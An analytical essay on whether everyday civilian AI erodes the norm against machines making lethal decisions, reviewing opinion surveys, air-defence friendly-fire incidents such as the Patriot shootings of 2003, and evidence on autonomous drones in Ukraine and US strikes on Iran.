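For the broadest of these surveys, by Jungherr and colleagues, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries in early 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identified targets for future air strikes, suggested attacks during a battle, or controlled a "defence system" that detected and destroyed enemy units without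 human intervention.

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the autonomous defence system lowest of all six. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4.) The same respondents agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

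The table gives average answers on seven-point scales. The last column combines four questions about AI's benefits to society.

| Country | The autonomous defence system is appropriate | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | AI benefits society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 | 5.00 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.49 | 5.24 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 | 4.69 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 | 4.45 |
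| France | 4.42 | 6.12 | 4.25 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 | 4.55 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 | 4.11 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 | 4.25 |
| Britain | 3.89 | 6.13 | 4.37 |

On average, then, Americans strongly endorsed the norm but still leaned slightly towards a system that breaks it. The wording probably explains part of this. "Defence" suggests protection, and "enemy units" could mean vehicles or drones rather than people. Americans answered very differently when Eriksson and colleagues asked about letting AI decide to launch conventional bombs or missiles. The average was 1.34, also on a seven-point scale.

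The averages also leave out people who gave no rating. About a fifth of Americans and a third of the French did not rate the defence system, mostly because they felt unable to judge. Respondents who rated none of the six uses tended to object more strongly to machine killing, so the averages probably overstate support.

### Belief in AI's benefits as a predictor

Jungherr and colleagues compared three attitudes that might explain why some people support military AI more than others: a belief that AI benefits society, a principled objection to machines that kill, and a willingness to use military force. They estimated how much support varies with the strength of each attitude among people of similar age, sex, education and other views.

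Across all six uses, belief in AI's benefits was by far the best predictor of approval. Willingness to use force came second, and the principled objection made no measurable difference. That last result is not very surprising, because someone can consistently oppose killer robots and welcome software that finds evacuation routes.

The autonomous defence system is a fairer test, and here the objection did matter. Jungherr and colleagues found that people one standard deviation higher in principled objection rated the system 0.17 points lower on the seven-point scale. But people one standard deviation higher in their belief in AI's benefits rated it 0.74 points higher, a difference more than four times as large.

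The model predicts that someone who scores 6 on AI's benefits will rate the autonomous system about 1.6 points higher than someone who scores 3 but matches them on everything else the survey measured. Scoring three points higher on principled objection would lower the predicted rating by only about 0.4 points.

This is the most direct evidence so far for the third step in the worry about everyday automation, that acceptance of civilian AI carries over to AI that kills. If people judged autonomous weapons only by a separate moral rule, their views on AI and economic growth should have little relation to their views on these weapons.

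### Liking AI and living with it

The survey measured opinions of AI, though, whereas the worry is about the effects of living with it. The four questions on benefits asked whether AI would expand the economy, help governments plan and manage crises, help parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with threats to its existence. None asked how often people used AI or how many automated decisions affected them. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with smart toasters may matter more than fear of killer robots, but they did not measure experience with any technology.

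Two of the results count against the idea that exposure to AI simply increases support for the autonomous system. Finland is one of Europe's most digital societies, yet Finns had the least belief in AI's benefits of the nine publics surveyed and were among the least supportive of the system. Older respondents supported it somewhat more than younger ones with similar attitudes, although older people generally use AI less.

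A survey at one point in time also can't establish causes. A trusting outlook could lead people to expect good things both from AI and from the army that uses it. Jungherr and colleagues expected people with more confidence in international rules and institutions to be less supportive of military AI, but they were more supportive, which hints at this explanation. Some respondents may also give high ratings to almost anything, which would exaggerate the link between seeing benefits in AI and supporting its use in weapons, and understate the effect of principled objection.

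A norm can also be strong even if it only weakly predicts who supports the weapons. If everyone in a country objected to machine killing equally strongly, the objection would predict nothing about who supports the weapons, even if it kept support low. In most of the nine countries, answers to the question about life and death averaged above 6 out of 7, so they could barely distinguish people who simply agreed from people who would never compromise. This can't account for the whole gap, since scores for the objection as a whole varied almost as much as scores for AI's benefits. Jungherr and colleagues also note that their question described a defensive system, and they expect the objection would have mattered more for an offensive one.

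Their least expected result was that people who saw greater risks in AI, such as mass unemployment or a loss of control over their lives, were slightly more supportive of military AI, including the autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may see AI as powerful and not want their country to lack a weapon that its enemies have. Alarm about civilian AI does not seem to protect the norm, but disappointment with it might, because people who saw little benefit in AI were the least willing to accept it in weapons.

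### Familiarity among Americans

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), which did ask about use, found much less carry-over. It surveyed 1,000 American adults in autumn 2018 and another 1,000 in autumn 2020 about four technologies that would need little or no human input: self-driving cars, automated surgery, defence against cyberattacks, and weapons that could choose targets and fire once someone had activated them.

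Respondents in 2020 also received a score from 0 to 5 for their familiarity with AI. They earned one point each for using AI at home, using it at work and letting it pick music or films. Two quiz questions about AI were worth a point each. About 65% scored 0 or 1.

Compared with people unfamiliar with AI, those very familiar with it were 9% more supportive of self-driving cars, 10% more supportive of autonomous surgery and 6% more supportive of autonomous cyber defence, but no more supportive of autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues had expected this. Americans may ride in a driverless car or have an operation, but most know autonomous weapons only from films and campaigns, so they learn little about these weapons from their experience of AI.

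Support for autonomous weapons also fell between the two surveys, from 40.7% to 31% (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022, *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*). AI was spreading through daily life in those years, evidently without making people more supportive of these weapons. But the surveys were only two years apart, and the pandemic began between them. Support for autonomous cyber defence fell by about as much, from 57.6% to 47.3%, so the decline was not specific to lethal uses.

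Polls over a longer period show that opposition has not collapsed. Charli Carpenter's survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), found that 55% opposed such weapons and 26% favoured them. Five years later, the poll reported in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* found 52% of Americans opposed and 24% in favour. A Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found 48% opposed and 39% in favour. Gallup asked about "AI-enabled weapons", a wider category that could include weapons with a person in charge, so the higher support may reflect the wording more than a change in opinion.

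### Why the two sets of results differ

The familiarity score that Horowitz and colleagues used combines measures that have opposite relationships with support for autonomous weapons and roughly cancel out. When they analysed the measures separately, people who used AI at home or at work were slightly more supportive, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Support was 0.14 points lower on a four-point scale for each correct answer on the quiz.

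This may also explain a puzzle in their 2022 paper, where experience with AI predicted support for autonomous weapons in 2018 but not in 2020. In 2018 they measured experience only by use at home and at work, without quiz questions. Users of AI may therefore have been slightly more supportive of the weapons in both years. The result for knowledge is less certain because the quiz was hard. One question required people to know that principal component analysis, a statistical technique, is not a form of "supervised learning", and some of the right answers must have been guesses.

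Frequent use of ride-hailing apps such as Uber was a better predictor of support than any use of AI. People who had used the apps more before the pandemic were more supportive of self-driving cars, as Horowitz and colleagues had predicted, since these people were already used to letting someone else drive. They were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, by nearly as much. It seems more likely that people who readily try new services are open to new technology in general than that a habit of handing over control extends to weapons, since Uber riders in 2020 were handing control to a human driver.

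Jungherr and colleagues measured approval of AI rather than use or knowledge of it, and a person can use AI all day at work while believing that it is bad for the country. The two studies are therefore compatible if approval of AI carries over to weapons and use alone hardly does. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) found the same link with approval in a survey of 2,500 Americans, conducted partly to see whether earlier findings still held now that people knew AI better. General support for AI was closely associated with support for lethal AI weapons, as were favourable views of military power and of American dominance.

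If this reading is right, everyday automation will weaken the norm only to the extent that it improves people's opinion of AI. It does not do so reliably. San Franciscans came to like robotaxis over two years of seeing them daily, while Americans in general grew less comfortable with the idea. The effect would then depend on whether civilian AI works well, which is closer to the learning that Anderson and Waxman predicted than to a habit that forms regardless of evidence.

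A survey that followed the same people for several years could settle much of this by showing whether those who started using AI, or came to trust it, later changed their minds about weapons. If views on weapons changed first, that would suggest that a general outlook influences both.

### A dispute over how to measure opposition

Some approval of everyday AI carries over to weapons, but how much this matters depends on how firmly people oppose autonomous weapons. Opposition is widespread. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 61% of almost 19,000 people in 26 countries opposed using them in war and 22% were in favour. Human Rights Watch (2019), which was leading a campaign for a ban, took this as a sign that the public increasingly expected governments to act.

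Michael Horowitz had already questioned how much such figures mean in a 2016 paper. He reported that Americans became more favourable to autonomous weapons when told that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect American troops. He concluded that opposition depended on context and that campaigners should be careful about claiming to speak for the public conscience.

Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that the best guide to public opinion is how people answer a plain question before anyone has given them reasons to lean one way. She also complained that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. He would have been the first to protest, she wrote, if she had primed people with stories of weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians.

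Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that his scenarios resembled arguments politicians would make. He added that plain questions are also biased, because the answers mix opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons. For example, a pacifist who opposes autonomous weapons may oppose rifles too.

A plain poll measures what people think now, and is the better evidence of the public conscience that the Martens Clause mentions. A scenario shows what people might think once a government starts making its case, which matters more for whether the norm can last. But campaigners would also publicise malfunctions, so an experiment that presents only the case for the weapons will exaggerate how far opinion would move.

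People's explanations suggest that some of the opposition could weaken. Carpenter asked her respondents to explain their answers, and openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes a first analysis of 500 comments. The most common reason for opposing the weapons was that machines cannot match human judgement in a complicated situation. Others mentioned accountability, empathy or the risk of error, and many just called the idea terrifying. Better software could in principle resolve the objections about judgement and error, but not those about accountability.

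Opponents give moral reasons more often when they choose from a list. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, two-thirds of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. People may endorse such a statement when they read it, even if they would not have thought of it first.

### Fewer errors and moral conviction

Researchers in Prague tested whether greater accuracy would make autonomous weapons more acceptable to people. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a military operation under a UN mandate in which the commander could send either a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. When the drones were otherwise alike, respondents tended to prefer the one with a human operator. But they became much more willing to accept the autonomous drone when they read that it was less likely to hit the wrong target. The researchers found only limited evidence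 that concern for human dignity lay behind the opposition.

Most such experiments had used American respondents, and many had made the enemy a terrorist group, which could have inflated support. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a similar test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, with either terrorists or an aggressive state as the enemy. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced people similarly in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

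These experiments suggest that civilian AI could influence views of weapons even if nobody becomes used to the idea of machine killing. Few people know how often an autonomous drone hits the wrong target, so they may judge it by the civilian AI they have seen. Someone who has watched driverless cars avoid cyclists for years may assume that the drone makes few mistakes, while someone who has seen a chatbot invent a court case may assume that it makes many. Either assumption could be badly wrong, because on a battlefield, unlike a city street, people are trying to deceive the machine.

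Moral conviction may not hold out against arguments about accuracy, and Horowitz and Maxey (2026) show why in *Morally opposed?*. They used two national surveys of Americans to separate two things that the debate often merges: whether people hold their view as a moral conviction, and whether their concern is what the weapon is or what it does. Combining the two gives four kinds of reasoning.

Anna is convinced that a machine must never choose whom to kill, so accident statistics won't change her mind. Ben is just as convinced that armies must spare civilians, and he opposes autonomous weapons because he thinks they will kill more civilians. Carla has a vague dislike of machines choosing whom to kill, though she wouldn't call it a moral matter. David has no moral view and wants to know whether the weapons work.

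Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents' reasons varied and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Ben's case matters because if he came to believe that autonomous weapons spared civilians, he might support them as fervently as he once opposed them, and might think it wrong to withhold them. A poll that counts people with strong moral feelings would group him with Anna, although only her opposition is secure.

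### What a rival's weapons do to opinion

Opinion can also shift without any new evidence about accuracy. In a survey experiment, DiGiuseppe and colleagues told some Americans that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons, which increased support for such weapons. Gallup found a similar shift when it asked people to suppose that another country was developing AI weapons. In a 2018 survey by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were doing so.

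This is the rival explanation applied to public opinion. In the Brookings survey, a sentence about a competitor moved opinion by 15 percentage points, whereas years of growing contact with civilian AI have had no such clear effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because a change of opinion during a survey may not last. But governments can repeat the message as often as they like. A hypothetical nuclear emergency can have a similar effect in a survey experiment, leading respondents to accept weapons they reject in principle.

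DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that the news about competitors did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People seem willing both to build the weapons and to negotiate limits on them. Many governments approached nuclear arms this way, and it leaves some room for a treaty even if the public accepts an arms race.

Real threats affect opinion less consistently than hypothetical ones. In 2018 the 26-country poll found the most support in India, where 50% were in favour, and in Israel, where 41% were in favour and 41% opposed. Both have hostile neighbours, but so does South Korea, where about three-quarters of people were opposed, and 62% of Poles were also opposed. In 2026 people in Taiwan, which is under pressure from China, gave the autonomous defence system its highest rating, while people in Finland, which has a long border with Russia, gave it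 one of the lower ratings.

The Taiwanese and the Chinese also believed most strongly in AI's benefits, so the threat to Taiwan may not explain why it differs from the other countries. This comparison between countries agrees with the one between individuals, but it covers only nine countries. Jungherr and colleagues also advise caution in comparing the national averages, because people in different cultures use rating scales differently. Their survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have the most experience of the weapons in question.

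### Whether opinion reaches governments

The worry about everyday automation assumes, as its last step, that weaker public disapproval frees states to act. Experiments with officials give this assumption some support. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force in a hypothetical crisis when they read that the public favoured it. Allison and colleagues cite experiments with British MPs and military officers that had similar results.

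Public opinion might also matter when officials don't consult polls. Horowitz and colleagues (2022) cite research by Joshua Kertzer that found officials and ordinary people think more alike about politics than most scholars assume. Ministers use chatbots and read about driverless cars too, so if approval of civilian AI makes voters more open to autonomous weapons, it may do the same to ministers.

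None of these experiments concerned autonomous weapons, and officials can defer to the public in a questionnaire without consequence. Actual policy is less encouraging, since the United States has not prohibited autonomous weapons even though opponents have outnumbered supporters in American polls since at least 2013. Public opposition may still have had some influence, because American officials continue to promise human judgement over the use of force and might otherwise have promised less.

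Opposition of this kind is a weak restraint because few people base their vote on it. Many have no view. In the 2026 survey, the share who said they could not assess any of the six military uses ranged from about 7% in China to 28.5% in France. People without a settled opinion tend to adopt one from leaders they trust. A government that wants autonomous weapons can announce that a rival is building them, and the experiments suggest that much of the public will support doing the same. Public approval would then be a result of the policy, though pollsters might mistake it for a cause.

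Which military uses of AI the public accepts may matter more than how strongly it feels about them. In all nine countries, the two lethal uses that kept a person in the decision had average ratings above the middle of the scale. Even in Britain, the most sceptical country, Jungherr and colleagues recorded an average of 4.67 for AI that identifies targets for air strikes and 4.45 for AI that suggests attacks during combat. An army that has an officer approve each suggestion can therefore expect little public resistance.

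## Military practice: how much human control remains in use

An officer's control over an attack he approves depends on how much time he has and what the machine shows him. Air defence crews were making quick decisions based on information from machines long before chatbots and driverless cars. The rival explanation holds that military practice can weaken the norm against delegating lethal decisions without help from civilian habits. If so, the norm should have begun to weaken in air defence.

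### Air defence and the last few seconds

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, protects ships from missiles that have got past their other defences. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at missiles without immediate human supervision, and can reportedly track six at once, according to Watts's submission to the British parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. If the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, it has about five seconds to hit the missile, which is too little time for a sailor to choose a target and aim. The crew decide when to turn on automatic mode and can order the gun to stop.

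The gun can also pick the wrong target. During a naval exercise in 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane instead of the target it was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, reaches much further and gives its crew more time. Its software classifies each object on the radar by its speed, height and course, and by whether it answers a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft recognise. The crew can make the system wait for an order to launch, or let it launch by itself unless someone intervenes.

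In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, and the plane had not answered the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have corrected itself if they had waited.

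A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. On 2 April another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. By later accounts, an officer told the crew to ready the launchers, but nobody gave an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. Nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements in that war were against Iraqi missiles, and the other two killed friendly airmen.

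*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes these shootings to a complex mix of human and machine causes. Afterwards, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant. The crew that shot down the Tornado were formally in control, since a person ordered the launch. But they had little information besides the software's classification, so their approval added almost nothing to it.

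### Whether air defence lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss developed the theory that practice can set norms. Bode then applied it to air defence with Tom Watts in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which catalogued 28 systems and examined several disasters. Bode and Watts found that as armed forces gave more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. The role left for people was "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may watch a screen for days while nothing happens, then have a minute to notice that the software has made a rare mistake.

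Bode and Watts argue that this experience, repeated in at least 89 militaries, has created an unspoken standard under which such a reduced role counts as adequate human control. No government proposed the standard or defended it in public, yet it undercuts the CCW talks on what human control should mean. Besides the ability to call off an attack, Bode and Watts would require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the system proposes.

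Most states reply that defence against missiles is a separate case, because the weapon guards a ship or base within set limits and its usual target is unmanned. This distinction is reasonable for Phalanx, since hardly anyone thinks the right to a human decision extends to missiles. It is weaker for Patriot, which also shoots at aircraft. Its target is unmanned only if the software has identified it correctly, and the men in the Tornado died because the software misidentified their aircraft.

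Another difficulty with the claim that air defence lowered the standard is that nobody had written down a higher one. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, more than 30 years after Phalanx entered service. Bode and Watts show convincingly that operators came to do less. It is harder to show that anyone's idea of what operators ought to do also changed, because the evidence for the unspoken standard is mostly the practice itself.

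A larger human role does not always prevent disasters either. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Bode and Watts would answer that the crew lacked the understanding of the situation that their standard requires.

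The Patriot shootings prompted some changes in how crews operated the system, but Bode and Watts note that they led to no wider reassessment of automation. According to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode found that the shootings also made people in the military more willing to talk about how air defence worked. So practice doesn't have to drift in one direction, because a failure can make armed forces re-examine arrangements they had stopped noticing, especially when the victims are their own.

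The precedent matters most if people use it to justify offensive weapons. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on American military AI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot alongside the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, as proof that weapons with autonomous functions are decades old. ARI uses the list to argue for stricter certification, but a government could use it to argue that a new attack drone raises no new questions. Bode and Huelss expect existing practice to shape rules in this way.

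### Loitering munitions and the Libyan report

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. It has been able to pick out an enemy radar by itself since the 1990s. Its successor, the Harop, also carries a camera. Bode and Huelss quote the manufacturer's claim that the Harop "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". They also cite press reports that Azerbaijan used one in a deadly attack on a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. An operator can also direct a Harop, so the drone may not have chosen the bus itself.

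The same uncertainty affects most weapons of this type. People usually approve their attacks, but some of the weapons seem able to attack without approval, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. A brochure describing what a drone might do is therefore seldom evidence of how it was used.

A UN report on Libya became famous because many readers overlooked this difference. In March 2021 a panel of experts described how forces allied with the Libyan government had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops, and it named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, as an example of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. It wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets around the world reported that an autonomous weapon might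 have killed people for the first time.

The panel described how the weapons were programmed but offered no evidence that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in the Libyan battle, or that one had killed anybody, so the case remains possible but unproven. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had reasons both to deny the story and to advertise the drone's machine learning to buyers.

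### Ukraine: from the last stretch to the target

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence, because both armies use huge numbers of drones, which leave wreckage behind. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS.

In the war in Ukraine, autonomy spread as a way to counter jamming. Engineers gave drones machine vision, software that recognises the target in the camera's picture and keeps homing in on it if the drone loses contact with the pilot. Russia began using it on its Lancet drones in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which notes that these drones still relied on people to distinguish targets.

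This guidance over the last stretch of flight, after a person has chosen the target, is the best-documented use of AI in the war. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reported that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 20% or less to around 70% to 80%, so a unit could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine (Breaking Defense, 2025). Bondar said at the time that Ukraine was "very far from killer robots".

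Software has since begun to help find the target as well. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes a video published in April 2026 by the Azov Brigade, a Ukrainian unit, in which a drone called the Hornet hits a Russian truck and a red square marks the potential target. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a report for Radio Svoboda, a soldier is delighted that AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when he may not see it at all. If he approves the attack, he is in the loop, but he is relying on the software to identify what he is attacking, much as the Patriot crew did.

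It is less certain whether drones in Ukraine have killed people without anyone approving the target. The earliest claim is about a test in 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without further human input. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the quadcopters had killed or destroyed targets including "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

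This is a manufacturer's claim, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting, and Small Wars Journal also reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he benefits if people believe the technology works. A drone that arrives later can film bodies and a burnt truck, but on a busy front its footage may not show how the people died.

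A Russian attack is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators told the New York Times that a person had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, but that the drone chose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks (Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

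They had several grounds for this. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, about six drones flew in the group, and none of them transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia. The minicomputer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that listed the types of object it should attack.

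The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one party to the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed was from two other drones. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but a minicomputer can also be used to navigate or to guide a drone to a target that a person has picked. The missing antennas are stronger evidence, because without a link nobody could have picked the tanks during the flight.

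Even if the investigators are right, the machine's choice was narrow. A person chose the petrol station, and the drone chose what to hit there. As far as anyone knows, it was not looking for people. It would still be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, since its sensors and software determined what it attacked. But the case would show such a weapon killing civilians it had not selected as targets. The test that Kokhanovskyy describes would be a clearer breach of the norm, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

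Such attacks may already be growing more common. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv did. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against the city in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their optical guidance.

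As recently as 2025, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* described fully autonomous weapons as largely a conceptual possibility. Jamming explains much of the change since then. Drones that guide themselves only over the last stretch still need a working link until the pilot has chosen a target, which gives armies a reason to automate further. A drone without an antenna gives the enemy nothing to jam. It also needs no pilot near the front, and Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets.

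The rival explanation predicts this sequence. The changes began in two armies that were jamming each other, and engineers made them to solve a military problem. But Ukraine fits only part of Bode and Huelss's theory. They emphasise standards that emerge from routine without anyone arguing for them, which describes air defence quite well. In Ukraine, however, manufacturers and ministers have deliberately pursued autonomy and talked about its advantages, while the formal ban on fully autonomous targeting has stayed in place.

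### The American strikes on Iran

The United States says that people approved the targets in its 2026 war with Iran, but AI helped them do it very quickly. American commanders said their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the bombing, which began on 28 February. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, confirmed that those forces were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data in seconds. He said people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when.

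Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the same division of labour in American operations, where AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets while a person keeps the authority to attack. Nothing officials have said about Iran suggests that software launched strikes by itself.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer for each because many teams worked at the same time and planners had prepared some of the targets long before the war. Outsiders can't judge how much control people had from an assurance that people made the final decisions. They would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, what reviewers could check independently of the software, and how many proposals reviewers rejected.

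One strike shows why independent checks matter. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing well over 100 people, according to Iranian officials. Early press accounts of an American inquiry blamed outdated information that treated the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. Those accounts did not establish that AI had proposed the target, and armies made such mistakes long before they had AI. But an officer who relies on the same outdated record as the software cannot catch the error when he approves a target, even if he sincerely believes he is making the decision.

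### What civilian technology supplies

Civilian AI could weaken the norm against delegating lethal decisions by changing what people think is right. The drones in Ukraine show that civilian industry can also weaken it by making autonomy cheap, even if nobody's moral expectations change.

The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told the New York Times that it sells the minicomputer to "students, developers and startups for a wide range of beneficial applications". The company does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. Other Russian autonomous systems use a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer popular with hobbyists, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska. The civilian and military technologies are so alike that Bode's team checks its findings about weapons against similar civilian products, whose technical documents are easier to obtain,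 according to the European Research Council.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 and hits its target 20% of the time, so an army spends an average of $2,500 on drones per hit. If adding a $200 computer raises the hit rate to 70%, each drone costs $700 but the average cost per hit falls to $1,000. A commander could prefer the second drone without changing his mind about letting machines make lethal decisions, particularly while a person still selects the target. Once the drone has a computer and camera on board, letting it select the target may require little more than new software.

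Phalanx and the Harpy came before modern consumer AI, and rich states would probably have built autonomous weapons without it. But civilian technology has let many more forces afford such weapons and improve them much faster. Phalanx was equipment for a navy, whereas the Hornet is made of polystyrene and costs $6,000. Russia takes existing AI tools, tests them in combat and expands the use of those that work, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), which summarises a report by Bondar.

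This makes it harder to restrain autonomous weapons by controlling their parts, since a rule that kept minicomputers from armies would also have to keep them from students. The ban on chemical weapons solved a similar problem by regulating the purpose for which people hold a chemical, but it has inspectors who can visit a factory, whereas nobody can inspect every drone workshop for software.

Civilian habits could still influence weapons through people who work on both civilian and military technology. Before Mykhailo Fedorov became Ukraine's defence minister, he was its minister for digital transformation and put many government services on people's phones. Someone with that background may be readier than a career officer to hand a task to software. But Russia developed similar drones, which suggests that conditions at the front mattered more than any one official's outlook.

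### What armed forces hide and what they advertise

Nobody condemns automating weapons that shoot at other machines, so armed forces have no reason to hide the practice and hide very little of it. Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* reports that Fedorov, as defence minister, announced the test of an interceptor that automates 95% of the process of destroying Russian Shahed drones. An operator still selected the target, but Fedorov presented the small human role as an achievement.

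Armies are almost as open about drones that attack soldiers after a person has chosen the target. The Azov Brigade published its video because it was proud of the strike. This openness shows that armies expect no criticism as long as a person has some part in the decision, even if that person could hardly see the target. It doesn't show that the norm has weakened, since most versions of the norm allow a drone to guide itself over the last stretch.

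Governments can also avoid the question through how they define autonomy. In 2017 the British defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon met that description, as Bode and Huelss (2017) pointed out, so Britain could promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up any it had. It classed Phalanx as "automated". Ukraine, by contrast, had no formal definition of autonomy when CSIS studied its forces, and its military used "autonomous" for almost any unmanned system, according to the resulting report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A Ukrainian announcement of an "autonomous" drone may therefore refer to an ordinary drone.

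Officials become much more careful when the subject is a machine that chooses people to kill. American commanders insist that humans decided what to strike in Iran. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially says it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. STM denied that its drone could do so. All of them evidently thought that admitting to autonomous targeting would hurt them, so the norm still has some force where it matters most.

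This reticence showed signs of weakening in 2026. At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, Kokhanovskyy said of his drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," according to Tom's Hardware. Hosting the event did not mean the embassy endorsed the 2024 test, but a manufacturer who depends on his government's goodwill would hardly have boasted there if he had expected to be punished for it.

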